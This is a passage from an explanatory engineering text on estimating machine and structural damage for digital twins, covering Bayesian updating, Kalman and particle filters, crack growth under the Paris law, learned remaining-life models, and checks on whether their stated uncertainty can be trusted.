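The *likelihood*, *p*(*z* | *x′*), is the probability of getting the new reading *z* from a pump in state *x′*. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible state *x″*, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

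A high vibration reading at the end of the first month may be indirect evidence of a wide gap. A wide gap alone doesn't change vibration, but the sand that widens the gap can also wear the impeller unevenly and unbalance it.

| State | Before the reading | Probability of a high reading | Product | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.66 |
| Worn | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.0160 | 0.22 |
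| Near failure | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.0725, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A high reading is 18 times as likely from a pump near failure as from a sound one, but the pump is still probably sound because so few pumps are near failure.

The result depends on estimated likelihoods. If sound pumps give a high reading 10% of the time instead of 5%, the probability of near failure after one reading falls from 0.12 to 0.075. The 0.90 figure is probably the least reliable of the three, because maintenance staff rarely leave a pump running until it is near failure.

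Damage models can also be very rough. *Fault Adaptive Control of Overactuated Systems Using Prognostic Estimation* (Bole, Brown and colleagues, 2010) simulates an actuator with three electric motors. It uses a rule from 1930 that the life of a motor's insulation halves for every 10 °C rise in temperature, and adds a spread in which one standard deviation changes the life tenfold. At 100 °C, the formula gives new insulation a life of about 31 years, with a range of 3 to 310 years within one standard deviation.

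One correction to the damage estimate needs no sensor. A bridge that is still standing cannot have a crack that would already have brought it down, so after each step Li and colleagues remove the failed states from the belief and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

### One reading or two

Suppose a second high vibration reading arrives a few minutes later, too soon for further wear to matter. If its error is independent of the first reading's error, the same calculation changes the probabilities from 0.66, 0.22 and 0.12 to 0.14, 0.38 and 0.48. After the first reading the pump was probably sound, but after the second there is almost an even chance that it is near failure.

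If the sensor has come loose and the second reading only repeats its earlier error, the belief should not move. The probability of near failure should stay at 0.12. To see why, write the correction for both readings together:

$$b(x)\;\propto\;p(z_2\mid x,z_1)\,p(z_1\mid x)\,\tilde b(x)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. An analyst who assumes independence replaces *p*(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) with *p*(*z*₂ | *x*), which is 0.05, 0.40 or 0.90 depending on the state. But if the second reading is certain to repeat the first, *p*(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) is 1 in every state, so the second reading should not change the estimate.

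Most real cases lie between full independence and exact repetition. Let *r* be the chance that the second reading merely repeats the first. The probability of a matching second reading is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*L*, where *L* is its usual likelihood.

| Chance that the second reading only repeats the first | Sound | Worn | Near failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
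| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

All four rows use the same readings and differ only in the assumption about their errors. No sensor reports this, so the analyst has to base the assumption on knowledge of how the sensors are mounted on the pump, what power supply they share and how they have failed before.

Wrongly assuming that sensor readings are independent does more harm the more often the software reads the sensor. If a sensor is stuck at a high value and is read every minute, an estimator that assumes independence would put the probability of near failure at 0.73 and of a sound pump at 0.01 after three minutes. Conversely, if the sensor on a failing pump is stuck at a normal value, each reading would raise the estimated probability that the pump is sound.

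Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats successive stress cycles on a bridge as independent, and that the resulting belief is overconfident if the cycles are positively correlated. One remedy they suggest is to count only the effective number of readings. If 100 correlated readings contain as much information as 10 independent ones, a calculation based on 100 understates the error in the average by a factor of about three.

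For the pump, a second reading would be more useful if it came from a different kind of instrument on a separate mounting. The analyst can also add "loose sensor" to the list of possible states, so that repeated high readings raise the probability of that explanation too.

### Main kinds of estimator

Three states are enough to explain the arithmetic, but a real gap or crack can have any size, and the estimator may also have to infer how fast it grows. The common methods differ in how they store the belief and where they get the damage model. The Paris law, in the fourth row, is a damage model rather than a complete estimator.

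| Method | What it needs | What it gives | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman-type filter | Equations for the plant and its wear, and the size of the noise | A best estimate and a spread | The belief has two separate peaks, which one bell curve cannot represent |
| Particle filter | The same, with noise of any shape, and more computing | A population of weighted guesses | None of the guesses is close to the truth |
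| Bayesian updating of a structural model | A detailed computer model and many runs of it | Probabilities for its unknown constants, including damage | The constants absorb errors in the model |
| Paris law | A starting crack size, a record of stress cycles and two material constants | Crack size over time | The starting size is wrong, or the crack is not in steady growth |
| Learned estimator | Many records that run up to failure | Often just a number for the remaining life | The new machine or its conditions differ from the training records |

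### Kalman-type filters

A Kalman filter stores the belief about a quantity as a bell curve, with a best estimate and a variance. For the pump, let the quantity be the lost capacity. The damage model predicts a loss of 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The latest speed command, converted to capacity, gives a loss of 13%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The filter moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading:

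$$\hat w=\tilde w+K\,(z-\tilde w),\qquad K=\frac{V}{V+R}$$

Here *w̃* is the predicted loss, *z* the loss according to the reading and *ŵ* the corrected estimate. *V* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the reading, so *V* = 4, *R* = 1 and *K* = 0.8. The corrected estimate is 12.4%. The variance falls from *V* to (1 − *K*)*V* = 0.8, giving a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

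The new variance does not depend on the reading's value. A reading of 30% would have moved the estimate to 26% and still left the standard deviation at 0.9 points, although a jump that large more likely indicates a faulty sensor or sudden damage. Li and colleagues point out the same weakness in their update of the average stress on a bridge, where the uncertainty shrinks with every batch of data, however anomalous. They suggest giving recent readings more weight or letting a surprising reading increase the uncertainty.

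The basic filter requires linear equations. An *extended* Kalman filter handles nonlinear ones by replacing each curve, at every step, with its tangent line at the current estimate.

Käki, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Health Aware Control Design for Extending the Remaining Useful Life*, apply an extended Kalman filter to a problem close to that of the cooling pump. An electro-hydrostatic actuator is a self-contained unit in which an electric motor drives a small hydraulic pump to move a piston, in this case for steering a vehicle. As the pump wears, more oil leaks back inside it. The filter infers the leakage from the flow, the speed and the pressure on each side of the pump:

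$$Q=D\omega-\psi\,(P_1-P_2)-C_eP_1+\varepsilon$$

*Q* is the measured flow, *D* is the volume the pump displaces per unit of rotation, and *ω* is its speed. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two pressures, *C_e* is a known coefficient for leakage to the outside, and *ε* is measurement noise. The internal leakage coefficient, *ψ*, is unknown, and the filter estimates both *ψ* and its rate of drift. When the pressures are known, the flow is linear in *ψ*, so the approximation in the extended filter introduces no error here.

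When the two pressures are equal, the leakage term in the equation disappears and the flow reading contains no information about *ψ*. The filter can therefore improve its estimate only while the pump is working against a load.

An error in *D* is a model error and would be hard to notice. Say the pump should displace 250 millilitres per second at its present speed, and 10 of those leak back. A 1% error in *D* would shift the expected flow by 2.5 millilitres per second. The filter would count that as leakage, making the leakage estimate wrong by a quarter.

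To get from leakage to remaining life, Käki and colleagues fitted a wear law to a single accelerated test, in which a gear pump ran on oil contaminated with particles. The law makes leakage grow in proportion to the speed and to the leakage already present, which gives

$$\text{RUL}=\frac{\ln S-\ln\psi_0}{\Theta\,|\omega|}$$

where RUL is the remaining useful life, *ψ*₀ the present leakage coefficient, *S* the value that counts as failure and *Θ* the fitted constant. By this formula, halving the speed doubles the remaining life. But the test pump ran at 1,000 revolutions per minute throughout, and a test at one speed cannot show how wear depends on speed. That part of the law is an assumption, and it matters a great deal if a controller is to extend the pump's life by running it more slowly.

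Käki and colleagues tested the whole scheme only in simulation. They compared two controllers but did not report the error in the leakage estimate.

Thuillier, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostics Aware Control Design for Extended Remaining Useful Life*, also use an extended Kalman filter to estimate damage and its unknown growth rate together, for a simulated rocket engine. They then project the damage forward, assuming the controller's current command stays the same, and count the time steps until the damage crosses a failure threshold. In their equations, the filter receives a noisy reading of the damage itself, which makes the task much easier than inferring a gap from flow and speed.

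A bell curve cannot describe a belief with two separate peaks. If the speed command has jumped, the likely explanations may be a severely worn impeller or an undamaged one with a faulty flow meter. A Kalman filter that tracks only wear would estimate moderate wear, which fits neither explanation.

### Particle filters

A particle filter stores the belief as many separate guesses, called particles, instead of as a bell curve. For the pump, the particles could be 1,000 simulated pumps, of which 950 are sound, 40 are worn and 10 are near failure. The software predicts by ageing each one with the damage model and some random variation, then corrects by weighting each one by the likelihood of the actual reading given its condition. A high vibration reading gives the three groups total weights of 47.5, 16 and 9, which are the products from the earlier table multiplied by 1,000. The software then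 draws 1,000 new particles at random in proportion to these weights, giving about 655 sound pumps, 221 worn ones and 124 near failure.

Each particle can include more than a state, for example a gap width, a wear rate and an amount of sensor drift, with any relationship among them. Together, the particles can represent two competing explanations for as long as the readings support both. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics* (Jia, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) cites a method by Zio and Peloni that estimates remaining life in this way.

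The method fails when no particle is near the true state. If a rare fault affects one pump in 10,000, a set of 1,000 particles has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Weighting and redrawing cannot create one, so the estimator will keep excluding the fault however strongly the readings support it. Repeated redrawing has a similar effect because it gradually fills the set with copies of a few particles. Adding random variation at each step, or keeping some particles in rare but dangerous states, reduces the problem but requires more computing.

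### Cracks and the Paris law

Wear is only one kind of damage. *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (2026) attributes up to 90% of structural failures to fatigue, in which repeated loading makes a crack grow. The usual damage model for fatigue is the Paris law, which *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics* (2025) gives as

$$\frac{da}{dN}=C\,(\Delta K)^m,\qquad \Delta K=Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

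Here *a* is the crack length and *N* is the number of load cycles, so the left side is the crack growth per cycle. *C* and *m* are constants that engineers determine by testing the material. The stress intensity range, Δ*K*, measures how much the stress near the crack tip varies in a cycle. It depends on the range of applied stress, Δ*σ*, the crack length, and a factor *Y* for the shape of the part and the crack.

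If the stress range and *Y* stay constant and *m* is not 2, the number of cycles for a crack to grow from *a*₀ to a critical length *a_f* is

$$N=\frac{a_f^{\,1-m/2}-a_0^{\,1-m/2}}{(1-m/2)\,C\,(Y\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi})^m}$$

For a riveted steel bridge in Sweden, Li and colleagues use an average *m* of 3, an average starting crack of 1 millimetre and a critical crack of about 15. With those values, the crack spends 39% of its life growing from 1 to 2 millimetres, and only 8% growing from 10 to 15. It is therefore small, and hard to detect, for much of its life. If the crack starts at 2 millimetres instead of 1, its life is 39% shorter than the engineers expect. Stress that is 10% higher than assumed makes the crack grow 33% faster, because the growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress.

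*From Data to Theory* (2026) notes that the law describes only the stable stage of crack growth, over a limited range of Δ*K*. Within that stage, *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) reports a reasonably good fit to repeated measurements of metal fatigue cracks. *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* objects that *C* and *m* are averages over different small-scale processes, and that engineers dismiss the remaining scatter as measurement error. The paper focuses on unusually resistant material, but the same averaging also hides the specimens that crack unusually fast, which safety engineers need to know about.

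Li and colleagues apply the Paris law to two real bridges without measuring a crack on either. They calculate the stress cycles from sensor readings of strain or cable force. They use each new batch of readings to update their estimate of the average stress range, then calculate the crack depth from it using the Paris law with constants from the literature. Because the readings never correct the crack depth directly, more monitoring makes the stress estimate more precise but doesn't fix an error in the starting crack depth or *C*.

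On a cable-stayed bridge in China, this method predicted an unacceptable risk for one cable in the 53rd month of monitoring, but gave no warning for a neighbouring cable. Inspectors found broken wires in the first cable in the sixth year. Li and colleagues conclude that the warning came before the damage, but the wires could have broken before the warning and gone unnoticed until the inspection. The Swedish analysis was retrospective and used five later batches of readings in place of a forecast, so it does not show how well the method would have predicted those readings.

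### Updating a model with data from similar parts

The same Bayesian calculation can use a full computer model of a structure. The engineer treats the unknown constants, such as joint stiffness and crack sizes, as the state. The engineer then runs the model for many combinations of these constants and assigns higher probabilities to the combinations that reproduce the measurements. Schneider's simulation of the offshore frame worked this way. The engineer can use the resulting probabilities to calculate the risk of failure.

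If the model is wrong in some other way, the update compensates by giving the constants wrong values. For example, a model that makes a bridge's supports too stiff will predict frequencies that are too high. If crack size is the only constant that can change, the update will match the lower measured frequencies by adding cracks that do not exist.

The starting probabilities matter most when the part has few readings of its own. Jia and colleagues take them from the histories of similar parts. Each part has its own *C* and *m*, and they use the histories to estimate the average and spread of these values across the population. For the power station, this would mean setting the starting probabilities for a new pump from the wear records of similar pumps, then giving more weight to the new pump's own readings as they accumulate.

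One test used eight aluminium joints that NASA had loaded repeatedly in a laboratory, with ultrasonic sensors whose signals indicated the crack length. Data from six joints set the starting probabilities. After a few crack measurements on the seventh, the average predicted remaining life was close to the actual 4,001 cycles. When the starting probabilities came from published material data instead, the actual life was near the top of the predicted range, so most of that range was too pessimistic. The published data also gave wider bounds on the crack length, but some measurements still fell outside them.

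Including the link between *C* and *m* also helped, making Jia and colleagues' predictions slightly narrower. A larger *m* with a smaller *C* can fit much the same growth record, so the two tend to vary together across specimens.

Their other test had a weaker result. They used data from three batteries to help predict when a fourth battery's capacity would fall from a nominal 2 ampere-hours to 1.4. For much of the time between the 20th and 55th charging cycles, the actual remaining life was outside the range that should have contained it with 95% probability. Later data corrected the estimate, but the delay would matter to a maintenance engineer who has to order a spare months ahead. Both tests used real laboratory measurements, but from only a handful of specimens under controlled loading.

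### Estimators trained on past failures

Learned estimators don't need an explicit damage model. Training software adjusts a neural network or a set of decision trees until it reproduces the remaining life at each point in many records of machines that ran until they failed. This approach suits machines whose wear is too complicated to describe with equations, but it requires failure records, which owners of pumps and bridges rarely have.

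Much of the research therefore relies on simulated failures. The most common test is C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of aircraft engines. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) describes a network with an average absolute error of 12.9 cycles on 100 simulated engines. Early and late predictions nearly cancelled out, leaving a mean error of 1.1 cycles, but the standard deviation was 17.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one engine in six would fail more than 17 cycles before the predicted time.

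Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, trained five types of model on simulated and real failures. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. *R*² was about 0.89 on the simulated engines, but the best result was about 0.34 on 2,444 hard drives that had failed in a company's data centres. Compared with always predicting the average, the typical error was about 67% smaller for the engine models but only about 19% smaller for the best hard-drive model.

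Engines and hard drives fail differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone. The scoring also favours the engines. Any remaining life above 125 cycles counts as 125. This cap applies to 39% to 49% of the training readings, and for those the model only has to recognise a healthy engine. The equivalent cap for the drives applies to 11%.

The field result may even be too favourable, because Hakyemez and Gökhan kept only drives that eventually failed. A model trained on such records doesn't have to distinguish drives that will fail from those that won't, whereas a maintenance engineer has to find the few failing machines among a healthy majority. Field results are also uncommon. Hakyemez and Gökhan cite an estimate that only about 24% of the data in recent work on remaining life comes from real operation.

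On the engine data, simpler models often did better than deeper networks designed for sequences of readings.

Another learned approach, similarity matching, searches past records for machines that deteriorated in a similar way and uses their lifetimes as the prediction. *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) notes that the method's reliability depends on having representative records that run to failure. For the cooling pump, representative records also need to come from pumps whose controllers were tuned similarly. If someone retunes the controller, the same wear may produce a different pattern of speed commands, and matching against older records can give a wrong prediction.

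### Adding physics to learned estimators

Hybrid methods use physical knowledge to make up for missing failures. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies of them. Some researchers add simulated examples to the training data, and others build a physical law into the network so that it cannot break it. A common alternative is to penalise violations during training:

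$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda L_{\text{physics}}$$

*L* is the total error that training tries to minimise. *L*_data is the mismatch with the recorded failures, *L*_physics is how much the estimates violate the physical rule, and *λ* is the weight given to that rule. For the pump, the rule might be that the gap never narrows without a repair. If the rule is wrong, perhaps because deposits sometimes fill part of the gap, a large *λ* makes the estimates less accurate.

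Two studies in the review concern pumps. Wang and colleagues (2023) added a model of the discharge pressure to a network for piston pumps, which let them estimate the leakage around each piston separately. Xu and colleagues (2024) made the outputs of a network for gear pumps correspond to quantities in a physical pressure model. An engineer could interpret the results more easily, but the network did not necessarily reproduce the pressure signal any better.

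Hybrids also use the Paris law. Braun and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, who had only a small sample of cracked aluminium specimens representative of aircraft structures. Pan's team penalised a network for departing from the law, and the estimates got worse when they removed the penalty. In *Integrated physics-informed learning and resonance process signature* (2025), a network predicts Δ*K*, *C* and *m* for laser-fused alloys in fatigue tests, and the law then gives the crack size. Crack size alone is not enough to identify the three values.

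The studies in the review consistently report more accurate predictions than conventional methods, but most of the evidence comes from lithium-ion batteries and bearings, which are cheap enough to run to failure in a laboratory. Braun and colleagues also find too little evidence for some other claims, such as that physics helps a network handle conditions outside its training data. Some studies don't isolate the effect of the physics. In one on bearings, the complete method performed best, but the study didn't test a version without the physical penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

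Few of the studies can be compared directly, because most solve a particular problem on a particular machine. Braun and colleagues call for shared benchmarks for comparing different ways of adding physics, and for hybrids that estimate their own uncertainty and are light enough to run alongside a working machine. *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* points out that building a hybrid still requires substantial knowledge of the physics. For a pump with an unusual kind of wear, that knowledge may be as scarce as the failure records.

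## Checking whether the stated uncertainty can be trusted

The Kalman filter in the pump example estimated the lost capacity at 12.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. Taken literally, this means there is a 95% chance that the true loss is between 10.6% and 14.2%. Whether that range can be trusted depends on which kinds of error the filter's calculation includes.

| Source of uncertainty | In the pump | Do more readings reduce it? | Does the filter's range include it? |
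|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | The flow meter fluctuates around the true flow | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown parameters | Nobody knows this pump's wear rate | Yes, if the readings can identify it | Yes, if the filter estimates it |
| Model error | The record of the new pump's performance is wrong | No | No |
| Damage outside the model | The shaft is cracking, but the model covers only the gap | No | No |

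### Narrow and wrong

Say the pump has really lost 10% of its capacity, but the record from when it was new overstates that capacity by 3 points. Every estimate of the loss then comes out 3 points too high. If each reading also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging more of them typically gives:

| Readings | Estimated loss | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 11.0% to 15.0% |
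| 4 | 13% | 12.0% to 14.0% |
| 100 | 13% | 12.8% to 13.2% |

None of the ranges contains the true 10%, and the one based on the most data looks the most convincing. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) likewise shows that fitting an inexact model to more data points shrinks the uncertainty band but leaves the mismatch.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed the best-known remedy, a separate term for model error. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) gives their equation as

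$$y(x)=\eta(x,\phi)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the reading under conditions *x*, *η* is the model's prediction with constants *φ*, and *ε* is the noise. The *discrepancy*, *δ*, is what the model would still get wrong with the best possible constants. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that leaving out *δ* often biases the constants. This is how the bridge model with overly stiff supports came to include cracks that did not exist.

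Adding *δ* only partly solves the problem, because many combinations of constants and discrepancy can fit the same readings. On the pump, 3 points of apparent loss could be wear or a mistake in the old record. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) stresses that reliable predictions beyond the measured conditions need meaningful information about the discrepancy. Readings at several operating points may provide some. For the pump, the most direct way to get it is to open the pump and measure the gap.

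Damage outside the model is harder to allow for, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed states. Suppose a vibration pattern has a probability of 0.0001 from a sound pump, 0.0002 from a worn one and 0.0008 from one near failure. If the prior probabilities of those states are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the updated ones are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07. These look unremarkable, but under the model such a pattern should occur only about once in 9,000 readings. That figure is the denominator in Bayes' rule, which most software calculates and then discards. An analyst who records it can check for a sudden drop below its usual size, which is a sign that none of the listed states is right.

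### Counting how often the damage is there

The most direct check on a probability is to count outcomes. Of 200 cases that the system gave a 10% chance of damage, about 20 should prove damaged. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times0.1\times0.9}\approx4.2$$

so anything from 12 to 28 is unsurprising. A count of 45 is almost six standard deviations too high. The real frequency is then about 22%, and the system is understating the risk by more than half.

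The sum assumes 200 independent cases. Twenty readings from each of ten pumps don't qualify, because a shaft that is cracked at one reading is still cracked at the next. The results can also mislead if maintenance staff open only the pumps that sound rough. They will then find more damage than the system predicted, even if its probabilities are right for the whole group. Opening a few pumps at random avoids this, but managers are usually reluctant to stop a pump that seems healthy.

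A system can also pass the check and be useless. If a tenth of all pumps are damaged, software that gives every pump a 10% chance of damage is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which pumps to open.

Small probabilities are the hardest to check, and they are often the ones that matter for safety. Among 2,000 cases each given a 0.1% chance of near failure, about two should be near failure. Finding four would not be unusual whether the true risk was 0.1% or 0.2%.

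### What "90% detection with 95% confidence" means

For cracks and corrosion, engineers usually ask how large the damage must be before the sensors find it. They answer this with a *probability-of-detection curve*, which plots the chance of detection against the size of the damage. To build the curve for hand-held inspection, testers record one signal from each of a set of known cracks, fit a line of signal against crack length, and calculate how often the signal would exceed the alarm threshold at each length. A US military handbook recommends using at least 40 cracks or other targets.

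Fixed sensors need a different calculation because they take many readings of a few growing cracks, and readings of the same crack are not independent. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, describe a simple solution, which is to keep one number per crack: its length at the first inspection when the signal exceeds the threshold. If these lengths follow a bell curve with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the chance of detecting a crack of length *a* is

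$$\text{POD}(a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\bar x}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value.

In one experiment, piezoelectric sensors monitored 13 cracks in beams like those in helicopter frames. They first detected the cracks at lengths between 4.35 and 6.5 millimetres, with a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68. The length at which the sensors would detect 90% of cracks is therefore 5.4 + 1.28 × 0.68, or 6.3 millimetres. Because 13 cracks are too few to estimate the mean and spread precisely, statisticians replace 1.28 with a larger factor, about 2.16 for this sample size, which gives 6.9 millimetres.

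The length with "90% detection with 95% confidence" is calculated so that, if many laboratories repeated the experiment with 13 new cracks each, about 95% of them would get a length at or above the one that the sensors really detect 90% of the time. It doesn't mean that the sensors find 95% of such cracks. Xia and colleagues at one point describe this kind of figure as the largest crack that an inspection might miss, which is too strong, because sensors that detect 90% of cracks of a certain length miss the other 10% and may miss some longer ones.

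The assumed shape of the curve can affect the result more than the arithmetic does. In an experiment with vacuum sensors and only ten specimens, the bell curve gave 3.0 millimetres and a distribution with a longer upper tail gave 4.5, though the data were consistent with both. Xia and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the distribution that gives the largest result, unless there is a physical reason to prefer another. A more elaborate method that uses all the readings gave 2.4 millimetres, but it needs more assumptions, and its fit implied a 1.7% chance that a crack's signal would weaken as the crack grew.

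Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so two detection curves are comparable only when both systems have the same false alarm rate. Two inspections that each have a 90% chance of detecting a crack will together detect fewer than 99% of cracks, because a crack that gives an unusually weak signal in the first inspection will probably give one in the second.

### Testing forecasts on machines that failed

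An analyst can test a forecast of remaining life by taking the record of a machine that ran until it failed, hiding the last part, forecasting from the rest, and comparing the forecast with the actual remaining life. Repeating this at many points on many machines gives the *coverage*, which is the share of forecasts whose stated range contained the actual remaining life.

Uncertainty ranges can come out too narrow if they are set using readings from engines that also supplied training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared two ways of setting 95% ranges on NASA's simulated engines. One used forecast errors on whole engines kept out of training. The other used errors on individual readings, some from engines whose other readings were in the training data. When one forecasting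 method was tested on new engines, the ranges set with whole engines contained the true value 96% of the time, and those set with individual readings did so 90% of the time. In the worst band of remaining life, the figures were 90% and 78%. The ranges set with individual readings were also about a quarter narrower, which made them look better despite their lower coverage.

Width matters even when coverage is good. The ranges with 96% coverage averaged about 80 cycles wide on a scale that stopped at 125, which is too wide for a maintenance engineer to plan much around.

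Many forecasts for one machine also provide less evidence than the same number of forecasts for different machines, because they tend to be wrong together, as they were for the fourth battery in the study by Jia and colleagues. When staff replace a machine before it fails, nobody knows when it would have failed. If the analyst leaves out such machines, those that failed early will be overrepresented in the remaining records.

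### Building a range from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the range directly from past errors, whatever method made the forecasts. Suppose the analyst has forecasts and true lifetimes for 99 earlier pumps that played no part in training. She ranks the 99 errors by size, ignoring whether each forecast was early or late. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the rule for choosing one of them:

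$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, *n* is the number of past cases, and *α* is the accepted share of misses. With 99 pumps and an accepted share of 5%, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 7 weeks and the forecast for the new pump is 40 weeks, the range is 33 to 47 weeks.

The method works because, if the new pump is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds without a damage model and without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. However, a 95% range requires at least 19 past failures. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of errors, and the range becomes infinite.

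The guarantee is an average over all pumps, so coverage could be 99% for sound pumps and 70% for those near failure. It also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. A pump with a new kind of damage is not exchangeable with the 99 old ones, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. On new cases from familiar conditions, the conformal methods gave ranges that contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as older concrete, hotter weather or an additional engine fault, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range.

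In a test on predicting the heating needs of buildings, the training data stopped at windows of a certain size, and the test buildings had larger ones. Methods based on decision trees repeated the last value they had learned, averaging about 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre when the true average was 25.4, and their 95% ranges contained the truth in only 2% to 4% of cases. Conformal calibration, which uses past errors to set the ranges, couldn't fix this because those errors came from buildings where the forecasts had been good. Another method's ranges contained the truth in every case in a dataset on ship turbines, but they were twice as wide as the whole span of possible values.

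A warning that conditions have changed does not show how much harm the change has done. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports on eight supply-chain forecasting tasks from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others. Standard detectors flagged a change in all eight, but their readings had almost no correlation with the size of the fall.

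A controller can also invalidate the guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a control policy based on these ranges may change future data. If the power station starts derating every pump with a short forecast, those pumps will wear differently from the 99 that supplied the errors.

Some versions of the method adjust the range as outcomes arrive. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes their guarantee as weaker when the data change in unknown ways, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. These versions suit a forecast that someone can check every hour, but a pump may provide only one outcome in several years.

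### Too few failures

A system that finds the damage in 30 trials out of 30 sounds reliable. But if its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is still 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

so the trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 9.5%. A single miss in the 30 would raise the limit to nearly 15%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and for 0.1% it takes about 3,000. No owner has 3,000 failing pumps of one type.

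False alarms are easier to measure than missed damage because healthy equipment is plentiful. Years of normal operation can show how often the system warns without cause, in real weather and with real sensors. Engineers have to rely largely on simulated damage and laboratory specimens to estimate how often it misses damage.

Simulation can supply any number of failures, and the analyst knows the true damage in each. It is useful for finding programming errors and for learning whether the sensors could detect a given fault at all. But if the same equations generate the damage and estimate it, the test contains no model error. Generating the data with a more detailed model only partly solves this. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin for a proposed reactor cooled by molten salt, including wear in its two main pumps. No such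 plant exists, so a detailed simulator supplied both the test measurements and the data for the twin's faster models. Agreement between the two shows that the faster models follow the simulator, which, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, may miss some physical behaviour.

Laboratory specimens contain real cracks, so they include the crack-to-crack differences that Xia and colleagues expect to be the largest source of variation. But they lack the history of a working structure, and in all three experiments a notch in the metal determined where the crack would start. In service, sensors age, glue weakens, people repaint the surface and temperatures swing. An aircraft system that has to work from −18 °C to 49 °C needs a detection curve that covers that whole range and remains valid after ten years of flying.

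### When the twin drifts from its asset

A digital twin may pass all these checks when new and fail them later. The asset wears, someone replaces an impeller with one of a slightly different shape, or a recalibrated meter starts reading 1% higher. The twin still contains the old constants, so it reports the difference as damage or misses damage whose effect cancels the difference. Theos and colleagues therefore list recalibration, retraining and replacement of individual models among the requirements for a reactor twin.

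Each correction uses resources, and an unnecessary one can spoil a good model. In *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, Najafi and Mirzaei (2026) treat correction as a series of decisions made without directly observing the twin's condition. They simulated a twin made of six linked models, in which an error in one passes to the next. The twin is either normal or has one of three faults: a noisy sensor, a wrong model of the plant or a drifting sensor. Software infers the condition from the gaps between prediction and measurement. It recognises drift 99.6% of the time and a wrong plant model about 80%, but a noisy sensor only 21%, usually labelling it as normal.

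The controller can do nothing or choose one of five corrections, and it scores points for the right choice and usually loses them for a wrong one. Najafi and Mirzaei ran 1,000 simulated trajectories of 20 seconds for each decision rule. These are five of the seven they compared:

| Decision rule | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true condition | 99.4 | 1.7 |
| Keeps a belief and plans ahead | 93.9 | 3.1 |
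| Waits for the same fault label twice in a row | 81.6 | 5.6 |
| Ranks the corrections afresh from recent labels | 72.9 | 6.8 |
| Never corrects anything | 66.6 | 5.2 |

Knowing the twin's condition perfectly would add about 5.5 points to the belief-based rule. That rule beats the ranking method by 21 points, mainly because it takes no action when the labels are ambiguous. Najafi and Mirzaei conclude that designers gain about four times as much from better planning as from perfect classification.

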